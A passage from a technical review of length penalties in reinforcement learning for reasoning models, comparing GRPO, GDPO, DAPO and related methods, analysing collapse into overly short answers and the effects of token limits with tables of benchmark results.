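GDPO calculates the advantages for correctness and length separately, which does not protect long right answers and can penalize them more than GRPO does. Suppose eight of 16 responses are right, and each response earns one point for being right and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. If only one response exceeds the limit and it is right, its correctness advantage is +1 and its length advantage is −3.87, for a total of −2.87. A wrong answer within the limit gets −0.74. GRPO would give both −0.88, since each earns one point. GDPO therefore penalizes rare violations of the limit more heavily, which is consistent with the lower rates of over-length responses in its results.

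Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms in the experiment described earlier, where responses could earn one point for correctness and one for length. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
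| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better on both measures with all three models, but none of them regained its original accuracy on this test. On the four easier tests, the smallest model also did better with GDPO, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. For the other two models, the differences on those tests were about a point or less, and some favoured GRPO.

The smallest model learned the easier reward first with both GDPO and GRPO, and its correctness dipped early in training. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO and kept improving. With GRPO, it began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

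An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also addresses GRPO's tendency to improve one reward at the expense of others. It rescales the rewards according to their variance so that they contribute evenly. This removes the need to tune the scales by hand, but it doesn't suit a developer who wants length to matter less than correctness. Its tests cover machine translation and instruction following.

### A lower weight or a conditional reward

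Liu and colleagues then tried two ways to give correctness priority in the 7-billion-parameter model. They reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and they tested a conditional version that gives the length point only to correct answers. The table again shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of over-length responses. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were over-length.

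| Length weight | GRPO, any answer | GDPO, any answer | GRPO, right answers only | GDPO, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

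When any answer could earn the length point, halving the length reward's weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. The share of answers over the limit rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, which was apparently low enough to offset the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Accuracy changed more smoothly. With GRPO, it rose with each reduction in the weight, by 3.1 points in total, so the weight had some effect even where the length figures hardly moved.

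The conditional reward changed the model's behaviour much more. At a weight of 1, it raised accuracy on AIME by 3.1 points with GRPO and by 4.6 points with GDPO. Correctness dipped slightly early in training and then recovered, presumably because the model could no longer earn the length reward for a short wrong answer. However, more responses exceeded the length limit, especially with GRPO, where 29.2% did.

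For GRPO at that weight, the conditional reward worked less well than reducing the weight on the ordinary length reward to 0.25, which gave the same AIME accuracy with only 4.9% of responses over the limit. With the conditional reward, GRPO's average over all five tests stayed at 68.3%, because small losses on three easier tests offset the gain on AIME. GDPO's average rose from 68.8% to 70.4%.

GRPO did benefit from the conditional reward when the weight was lowered to 0.25, with its average rising to 70.6%. The inequality for right answers may explain why. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right and ten of those are within the limit. At a weight of 1, the mean reward is 1.375, so training discourages a right answer over the limit, which earns only 1. At 0.25, the mean is about 0.91, so training reinforces the same answer.

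This cannot be the whole explanation. With GDPO, the advantage for long right answers changes sign at a weight of about 0.45, close to GRPO's 0.4, yet lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised GDPO's average only from 70.4% to 71.2%. Negative advantages for long right answers evidently do less damage in some settings than Li, Chen and colleagues suggest.

Liu and colleagues also report that the weight has a more predictable effect with the conditional reward. The GRPO column supports this, since the share of over-length responses grows with each reduction in the weight. But in the GDPO column, the share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then hardly changes.

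The conditional reward also worked with GDPO on programming problems, where a response earned the length point only if its code passed every test case. GDPO's average pass rates on four test sets were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, with similar shares of over-length responses. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer over-length responses on all four sets.

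### Removing the standard deviation

A simpler way to stop GRPO from magnifying a small length term is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. At a weight of 0.01, the four right answers in the first table then have advantages between +0.0015 and −0.0015. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, the right ones get about +0.5 and the wrong ones about −0.5, so correctness dominates the update again. This fits Arora and Zanette's finding that adding the division to their method was harmful.

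Kassenaar and colleagues leave out the division for this reason. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to choose between very brief, short and long reasoning at the start of each response. On MATH-500, the average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. So training can work without the division, but the choice of reasoning length and the token limits on the two briefer modes also affected these results.

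*TRiMS* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than of each group, to stabilise training when strict token limits leave very few right answers. If one answer in 16 is right, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. With a batch standard deviation of 0.5, its advantage would be about +1.9. The change also keeps the length weight from cancelling when every answer in a group is right, because the denominator no longer depends on that group alone.

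Leaving out the division can also weaken a reward the developer wants the model to learn. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external software tools. The model could earn between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of its calls and 1 point for using the required format. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Algorithm | Accuracy of tool calls | Responses in the correct format |
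|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, probably because the format reward has a much smaller range than the reward for correct calls. When all the calls in a group are equally good, GRPO scales up differences in format, just as it scales up differences in length among right answers.

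## Collapse into answers too short to reason in

A length penalty can shorten responses for hundreds of training steps without reducing accuracy, probably because the model first drops repeated checks and other text it does not need. If responses keep getting shorter, the model also drops steps it does need, and accuracy falls sharply.

Lee and colleagues studied such collapses by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with 11 different rewards and otherwise identical settings. Each run used GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per group. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens per response. One reward subtracted up to 0.3 points from every response in proportion to its length. After 400 steps with this reward, the model still scored 86.8%, with an average of 3,279 tokens. By the end of training, it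 scored 68.0% with an average of 561 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 had fallen from 30.0% to zero.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also saw length fall first when it trained a model with GRPO on a single harmful example. The average response went from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20, and accuracy on several tests fell afterwards. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a similar sequence under a fixed length penalty. For a while the model answered with little visible reasoning, but further training removed the reasoning too quickly for the model to keep its queries tied to the user's input.

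A fall in response length can therefore be a sign of collapse, but an ambiguous one, because the penalty is meant to shorten responses anyway.

### Varying the reward for wrong answers

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the reward formula for right answers fixed and varied the one for wrong answers. A right answer earned 1 + 0.3 × (1 − length / limit), and a wrong one earned −β × (1 − length / limit). The limit was 8,192 reasoning tokens, and β is the weight on wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with average tokens per response in brackets.

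| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% (5,142) | 87.8% (4,753) | 89.2% (4,666) | 88.0% (4,793) | 88.2% (5,111) |
| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 88.0% (3,366) | 86.8% (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0% (3,937) | 80.6% (1,634) | 76.0% (1,598) | 83.8% (1,823) | 87.6% (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 62.8% (832) | 82.8% (1,812) |
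| 1,000 | 87.8% (2,571) | 55.8% (984) | 62.4% (881) | 56.0% (594) | 67.8% (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 61.8% (991) | 66.2% (1,453) |

All three runs that applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, even with its weight, β, at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on right answers. When β was 0, so that the length term applied only to right answers, one of the two runs collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers makes collapse almost certain, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse.

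Five runs are too few to establish this. Only one did not collapse, and if which one was random, there was a 40% chance that it would be one of the two with β at 0. A larger weight also did not lead to an earlier collapse, as the run with β at 0.1 kept its accuracy longer than the other two runs with a nonzero β.

The run that did not collapse had also deteriorated more than its MATH-500 score indicates. Its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems. Its responses were still getting shorter at the last checkpoint, so it may have been collapsing in the same way, but more slowly.

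### The proposed explanation

Lee and colleagues describe two pathways to collapse, one of which starts with a length penalty on wrong answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the penalty gives longer wrong answers a slightly lower advantage than shorter ones, and the effect builds up over thousands of updates. In an all-wrong group, they argue, GRPO's division by the standard deviation occasionally produces enormous advantages as the lengths become similar, and these drive the model towards empty reasoning.

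In the second pathway, chance events early in training shorten right answers too much, and the same process then takes place among them. This would explain why one of the two correct-only runs collapsed.

The first pathway is inconsistent with the reward formula that Lee and colleagues published. With β at 0.1, a wrong answer with 2,000 reasoning tokens gets a reward of −0.076 and one with 6,000 gets −0.027, so the longer wrong answer scores higher. The appendix repeats the formula for all three weights, but the theory and its proof assume that longer wrong answers score lower. The code may differ from the published formula. If it does not, the three runs collapsed even though longer wrong answers got a small bonus, and a more likely cause is the reward for short correct answers, which all five runs used.

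Results from other rewards in the study are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues' version of GRPO-LEAD, a published method, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, and it ended at 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. ReCut, another published method, gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which favours longer wrong answers, and it ended at 65.6% with 943 tokens. Of the rewards whose formulas appear in the appendix, only the penalty on every response gives longer wrong answers a lower reward.

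The claim about enormous advantages is also mistaken. In a group of two, each length lies half the difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however close the lengths are. Lee and colleagues derive this value before stating that the advantage diverges. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed the square root of 15, or about 3.9. Under GRPO, the length term does keep its full effect when the differences in length become trivial, as the cancellation of the weight in uniform groups implies, but that effect is bounded.

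All-wrong groups were probably also uncommon. Lee and colleagues calculated that a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in 2.8% of groups. All-right groups were probably far more common, since the model started at 88.8% on MATH-500, and a model with 90% accuracy gets all 16 answers right in 19% of groups.

In mixed groups, a weight of 0.01 has very little effect. Two wrong answers at opposite ends of the length range differ by 0.01 points, or roughly 0.02 in advantage, while a right answer and a wrong one differ by more than 2 in advantage.

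### Collapsed models earn less reward

The test results suggest that a model does not earn more reward by collapsing into short answers. The table gives estimates of the average reward per MATH-500 problem, calculated by putting the published accuracies and lengths into the reward formulas. The estimates are rough because the published lengths include the final answer as well as the reasoning, and because the models were trained on different problems. They also leave out a point for correct formatting.

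| Run | Before training | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every response | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Correct-only, collapsed | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Correct-only, held | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

In both collapsed runs, the reward, which training was supposed to increase, rose at first and then fell below its starting value. The fall was large in the correct-only run.

This is possible because GRPO compares responses only with others to the same problem. If 16 right answers to an easy problem differ in length, the update favours the shorter ones, even if learning to be brief makes the model fail on a harder problem. Failures on the harder problem also lower that group's mean reward, so the advantages don't reflect that the model used to do better. Once all 16 responses to that problem are too short to succeed, training has no successful longer response to reinforce, and the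 model has little chance of recovering. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for a collapse with a correct-only term without requiring advantages to become extremely large.

### Collapses with correct-only terms

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) found a collapse in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GRPO on problems it had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Arora and Zanette's length penalty, at a strength of 0.2, applied only to correct answers, and wrong answers all earned zero. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

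The proposed remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of right answers and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. The rest receive the plain 0-or-1 reward. The table compares the results, with average tokens in brackets. The early checkpoint comes from the same kind of run as the collapsed one, but from before the collapse. The collapsed run and the GRPO-λ run had the same number of steps.

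| Test | Before training | Penalty on all groups, early | Penalty on all groups, collapsed | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% (2,370) | 95.4% (1,323) | 94.6% (250) | 95.5% (1,114) |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% (5,577) | 94.2% (2,874) | 86.0% (507) | 96.0% (2,990) |
| AMC 2023 | 91.3% (9,452) | 92.8% (4,933) | 75.9% (874) | 94.4% (4,751) |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1% (15,326) | 71.9% (9,266) | 32.1% (2,037) | 74.4% (8,714) |

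The collapsed model lost almost no accuracy on school-level problems, where 250 tokens were enough, but it lost more than half its accuracy on AIME. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed the collapse.

GRPO-λ kept its accuracy for the 100 steps that Dai and colleagues report. The ranking is relative, so if the model is weak, even the best fifth of groups may contain mostly wrong answers. The ranking also tends to select groups whose answers are all correct, where GRPO gives length the most influence. The method probably helps mainly by rewarding the other four fifths of groups for correctness alone. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy was hard to maintain when the selected share was too large, and that very easy training problems made response length fall rapidly.

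In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also gave wrong answers zero regardless of length. They recorded the shortest right answer found so far for each problem. A right answer earned 1 point if it was at most 10% longer than that record, and a smaller fixed amount otherwise. They varied the smaller amount while training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Reward for a long right answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
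|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% (4,636) | 27.9% (12,019) |
| 0.7 | 84.8% (2,343) | 35.8% (7,556) |
| 0.5 | 82.2% (1,417) | 28.8% (5,350) |
| 0.3 | 70.4% (651) | 16.9% (2,780) |
| 0 | 43.6% (314) | 7.9% (1,510) |

At 0, a long right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the collapse is unsurprising. At 0.3, every right answer still gets more reward than any wrong one, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell by more than 10 points. Bian and colleagues chose 0.5 as the default because it shortened responses considerably without lowering accuracy on either test.

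These results also count against another of Lee and colleagues' conclusions, that rewards with a fixed step at a threshold are immune to collapse because they do not change with length on either side of the threshold. Bian and colleagues' reward has such a step, but its threshold tightens whenever the model finds a shorter correct answer, so it keeps pushing the model toward shorter answers in a way that a constant threshold would not.

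### Penalties on wrong answers without a collapse

A length term on wrong answers does not always cause a collapse either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, trained three Qwen3 models with the Kimi penalty, which takes reward away from long wrong answers. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, which Lee and colleagues also used, went from 90.8% on MATH-500 with 5,777 tokens to 89.4% with 2,718. Chen and colleagues' groups of five, their penalty for drifting from the starting model, or their shorter run may have made training more stable.

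They also tested GRPO-λ. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, with token use as a share of the original model's in brackets.

| Model | Correctness only | Kimi penalty | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% (90%) | 78.4% (53%) | 79.9% (63%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3% (87%) | 77.6% (53%) | 77.5% (62%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.1% (88%) | 60.7% (58%) | 61.9% (68%) |

GRPO-λ was slightly more accurate than the Kimi penalty on two of the three models, but it used more tokens. Both were less accurate than training on correctness alone, and the gap was widest for the smallest model. GRPO-λ may prevent a collapse, but in this test it still reduced accuracy.

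*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward applied only to correct answers with one applied to all answers. The second gave lower accuracy and longer responses. Lee and colleagues also favor the first design, but they reported a different harm from the second.

*PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse with a length penalty that, as the paper writes the reward, also covers wrong answers. Training accuracy fell abruptly after about 150 steps while responses kept shrinking. The paper calls this baseline a cosine reward, but it is Arora and Zanette's sigmoid penalty with the mean and standard deviation of length taken over all responses instead of only the correct ones. It is unrelated to the cosine length reward.

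The published test scores for this baseline show a much smaller drop. It scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and 47.0% on AIME 2024, 4.0 and 5.7 points below the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These scores probably come from a checkpoint before the worst of the fall.

### Is there a minimum length?

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, suggest that each model has a capacity threshold, a length below which it can no longer solve the problems and accuracy drops suddenly. Their powered length penalty is meant to keep the pressure low on problems that need long answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right one earns

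$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

With α at 4, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.20 to 1.40. Cutting one from 10,000 tokens to 2,500, also by three quarters, raises the reward only from 1.04 to 1.08.

Ling and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 3,200 school-level problems from GSM8K and averaged three runs per setting. The larger model's results fit a threshold quite well:

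| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

On MATH-500, accuracy changed little until the average response length fell below about 1,400 tokens, then dropped by nearly 10 points. Dai and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-8B on AMC 2023. With GRPO-λ, response length settled at around 5,000 tokens, while with the ordinary length penalty it fell further and accuracy declined.

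The smaller model's results fit this pattern less well. When α rose from 20 to 30, its AIME responses grew slightly, from 12,192 to 12,391 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 21.7%, so the drop evidently had some cause other than shorter responses. A threshold in average length is also hard to interpret, because the necessary length varies between problems and a model may learn to solve the same problem in fewer steps.

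Very short responses are not necessarily a failure, because dropping the reasoning does no harm where it doesn't improve the answer. After training with the powered penalty, only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K responses contained a separate block of reasoning, compared with all of them before, while all 30 AIME responses still had one. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* concludes that the model in its experiments stopped reasoning because guessing a label directly earned at least as much reward.

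Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, argue against penalising the number of tokens, because redundant tokens are harder to identify than redundant steps. In their experiments, two token-based penalties made a 14-billion-parameter model break its reasoning into 52 and 142 segments per response, up from 27 without a penalty. One of these models also wrote longer responses on average. Penalising the number of segments avoided this, but with GRPO it saved only 6% of tokens compared with no penalty, at nearly the same accuracy. The experiment therefore does not show that segment penalties would prevent a collapse under stronger pressure to shorten responses.

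### Why hard problems suffer most

A length penalty reduces the reward more when a problem needs a longer solution. Feng and colleagues calculate that with a penalty of α per token on every response, a solution of L tokens gets a higher reward than giving up immediately only if α is below 1/L.

Their calculation assumes that a long attempt always succeeds and a short one always fails. If reasoning instead raises the chance of a right answer from q to p, it increases the expected reward only if p − q exceeds αL. Lee and colleagues' penalty on every response subtracts 0.22 points for 6,000 tokens. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by guessing whenever 6,000 tokens of reasoning would raise its chance of success by less than 22 percentage points. That includes many hard problems, where most attempts fail.

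A length term that applies only to correct answers has a different effect. In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward for a correct answer is 1.08 at 6,000 tokens and close to 1.30 at almost none. A quick answer therefore has a higher expected reward than a 6,000-token one if it keeps at least 83% of the longer answer's chance of being correct. On a problem whose answer the model cannot guess, reasoning always has the higher expected reward. On an easy problem, the model can gain by letting its accuracy fall from 95% to 80% if it saves enough tokens. The incentive to sacrifice accuracy is therefore on easier problems, although the model may start to answer harder ones too quickly as well.

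*Think Dense, Not Long* attributes the damage partly to using the same fixed penalty on problems of different difficulty. The penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems but is too weak to remove redundant text from easy ones. The paper proposes calculating separate advantages for correctness and length, and comparing the lengths of correct answers only with each other. The length advantage is then multiplied by the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. If two of eight answers are correct, length has a quarter of the weight it would have if all eight were.

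The ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supports using this multiplier. Removing it lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9% but left accuracy on MATH-500 almost the same. But the results for a plain penalty look quite different from what the mismatch predicts. The table shows them for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the DeepSeek model with further reinforcement learning.

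| Test | Correctness only | Plain length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.2% (1,424) | 77.2% (224) |
| MATH-500 | 89.5% (2,843) | 89.1% (2,036) |
| AMC 2023 | 82.3% (4,468) | 79.4% (3,226) |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8% (7,994) | 27.5% (6,437) |

The run with the penalty lost the most accuracy on the easiest test, where it fell 10 points. The penalty may not be the only cause, because that run used GRPO, while the run without a penalty used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. Still, such a loss on school-level problems would be expected if GRPO magnifies length differences in groups where every answer is correct. The multiplier equals 1 in those groups and so has no effect there, but the full method also omits the division by the standard deviation. The full method scored 86.9% on GSM8K with 672 tokens.

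The ablation also complicates the paper's other diagnosis, that wrong answers dilute the length baseline and exaggerate the penalty. Putting wrong answers back into the comparison lengthened responses to MATH-500 from 3,248 tokens to 3,973, although an exaggerated penalty should have shortened them.

Feng and colleagues also scale their penalty by the share of right answers, from zero when none are right to full strength when all are. To protect the opening of each response, they have the model continue from up to 512 tokens of a solution written by its original version for the first 100 training steps, and this borrowed opening gradually shrinks to nothing. With both measures, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500, compared with 90.2% without the borrowed opening and 80.2% without the scaling. With neither, accuracy ranged from 96% on the easiest level to 7% on the hardest.

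Training can also concentrate on easy problems because a group of responses that all score zero gives no learning signal. *DLER* (2025) reports that under a strict token limit, all 16 responses to many problems ran over and scored zero. The model learned mostly from problems it could already answer briefly, and its responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. When groups that were too easy or too hard were filtered out, the model used more of the limit.

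### An adaptive length term

Lee and colleagues' own remedy, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), changes both the length target and the weight during training. A wrong answer has no length term. A right answer earns

$$1 + \alpha \times \frac{\log(1 + 5(1 - \text{length}/B))}{\log 6}$$

The budget B is 85% of a running average of the reasoning length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time. If accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points over the last 100 steps, α falls by 5% instead. α stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

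As printed, the formula is undefined for a right answer more than 2% longer than the running average, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. The software must treat these answers differently. Each token saved is worth more as the moving budget B shrinks, so most of the protection against collapse has to come from α. GRPO cancels α in groups where every answer is right, so lowering α after a loss of accuracy eases the pressure to shorten only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

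ACOER nevertheless gave good results:

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% (5,553) | 88.8% (4,091) | 88.4% (2,134) |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% (7,958) | 77.6% (6,277) | 78.1% (3,509) |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% (13,298) | 33.3% (11,836) | 36.7% (8,922) |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% (9,579) | 56.2% (7,982) | 55.3% (5,177) |

It cut the tokens on MATH-500 by 62%, whereas training on correctness alone would have cut them by 26%. The cut was proportionally largest on the easiest level, from 2,814 tokens to 603, with accuracy unchanged at 97.7%. On the hardest level, responses shrank from 8,404 tokens to 3,986 and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That drop amounts to five problems out of 134 and may be due to chance, since accuracy rose on MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 hard problems.

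It is harder to judge whether ACOER prevents collapse, because Lee and colleagues report only one training run of it, on one small model. One of their two runs with a fixed correct-only term also avoided collapse for 1,200 steps, so ACOER's single success could easily be luck.

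## Token limits and reasoning cut off before the answer

A token limit penalizes length even when the reward formula has no length term, because a response cut off before its answer scores zero, however sound its reasoning. Some developers deliberately set the limit far below the model's usual response length so that only responses that finish within it can receive a reward.

### What a limit rewards

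Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write this reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and length} \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where τ is the limit. This is a correct-only length term with a single step. Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a right answer of 500 tokens earns the same as one of 3,900, so the reward does not ask for brevity below the limit. It does favour a safety margin, because a model cannot control exactly how long a response will be.

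Responses cut off at the token limit get the same reward whether or not their reasoning is sound. Suppose eight of 16 responses would reach the right answer with more room, but four of those eight run past the limit. Without the cutoff, all eight would have an advantage of +1. With it, the four that finish get +1.73, and the four that are cut off get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. Training then discourages every token in those four responses, including the correct steps.

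Unlike a model cut off by the token limit, a model that has learned to stop early ends the response itself and gives an answer, though often a poor one. Raising the limit helps when responses are being cut off, but not when the model stops after 200 tokens. Cut-off responses and responses that end too early both lower accuracy, so developers have to track the share of responses cut off separately from the accuracy of the finished ones.

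The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that overall accuracy on the training problems kept rising during the first stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply in the first 100 steps and then rose slightly. The early gain must have come from finishing more responses. For example, if the share of responses that finish rises from 50% to 80% while accuracy among them falls from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy rises from 40% to 48%. The responses that newly finish probably belong to harder problems and pull the average down, so the fall doesn't prove that the reasoning got worse.

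### DAPO's two treatments

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that punishing a sound response only for its length can send a confusing signal about whether the model's reasoning was valid. The researchers tried two remedies.

One, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off responses out of the update. Training then neither encourages nor discourages their tokens.

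The other, soft overlong punishment, adds a penalty that grows linearly through a buffer just before the limit:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if length} \le \text{limit} - \text{buffer} \\ \dfrac{(\text{limit} - \text{buffer}) - \text{length}}{\text{buffer}} & \text{inside the buffer} \\ -1 & \text{beyond the limit} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set the limit at 20,480 tokens and the buffer at 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Before the penalty is applied, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1.

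| Response length | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 19,456 tokens | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens | −1 | – | −2 |

A right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1, so right answers always score higher. Each token in the buffer lowers the score by about 0.00024 points, and tokens before the buffer have no effect. Unlike a plain limit, the slope also penalizes answers as they approach the limit. Right answers of 17,000 and 20,000 tokens would score the same under a plain limit, although the longer one nearly reached it.

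The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques one at a time. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + looser clipping | 38% |
| + sloping penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + discarding uniform groups | 50% |

The two length treatments account for nine of the 20 points. But each gain depends on the order in which the techniques were added, and three points on a 30-question test is about one question. In the table, the filtering also appears to stay on when the penalty is added. If so, the −1 for cut-off responses could affect the update only through the group's mean, and most of the three points would come from the penalty's slope.

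The sloping penalty is now common in reward formulas. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, starts the penalty at 6,000 tokens and raises it to a maximum of 0.5 points at 8,000, so a 7,000-token response loses 0.25. *FLOORA* (2026) uses DAPO's version unchanged for a model that designs floor plans.

*Apriel-Reasoner* multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the fraction of responses in its group that are correct. If four of 16 responses are correct, a correct answer halfway through the buffer loses 0.125 points instead of 0.5. Wrong answers and cut-off responses always get the full penalty, so a model cannot benefit from the reduced penalty by running to the limit.

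The penalty is mild because it starts late. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) starts its penalty once a response is twice as long as the reference answer. When the reference is a short phrase, this becomes an ordinary length penalty and no longer targets responses near the token limit. A larger penalty can also lower performance. *DARTS* (2026) reports drops of 2% to 7% across its tests with a larger version of DAPO's penalty.

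### When leaving out cut-off responses helps

Overlong filtering removes an unfair penalty, but it also leaves nothing to discourage the model from running on to the token limit. Whether it helps seems to depend mainly on how tight the limit is.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested filtering at each stage of a training run whose limit rose from 8K to 32K tokens. Filtering stabilised training and improved results at 8K, but at 32K the model did better without it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found a clear benefit at 8K, but at 20K filtering tended to make responses longer.

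*Part I* offers a likely reason. In models already trained to follow instructions, a growing share of the cut-off responses were stuck repeating themselves. Many responses cut off by a tight limit contain good reasoning that needed more room, whereas more of those cut off by a generous limit are probably endless repetition, which deserves a low score.

Filtering does not always help at 8K, since the Skywork researchers saw no clear gain from it at that limit. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither of DAPO's treatments, filtering and the sloping penalty, helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn a number puzzle. Of the methods compared, filtering produced the longest responses, and the sloping penalty, with a buffer of 2,048 tokens, produced the shortest.

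*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that write code. When the researchers ignored all cut-off responses during training, performance rose quickly and then fell, while responses grew towards the token limit and became less varied. Ignoring only 30% of cut-off responses made responses grow almost as fast. Training was steadier and final performance was better when the researchers ignored only those cut-off responses that contained no repeated sequences and whose answers had not been judged incorrect.

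Filtering out responses that reach the token limit can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from practice, describes a run in which good responses routinely reached the limit. Filtering them out discarded most of the batch, and the few responses left in each group rarely differed in score. The reward stopped improving, and the loss did not show why. The remedy was to raise the limit so the responses could finish.

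### The DLER recipe

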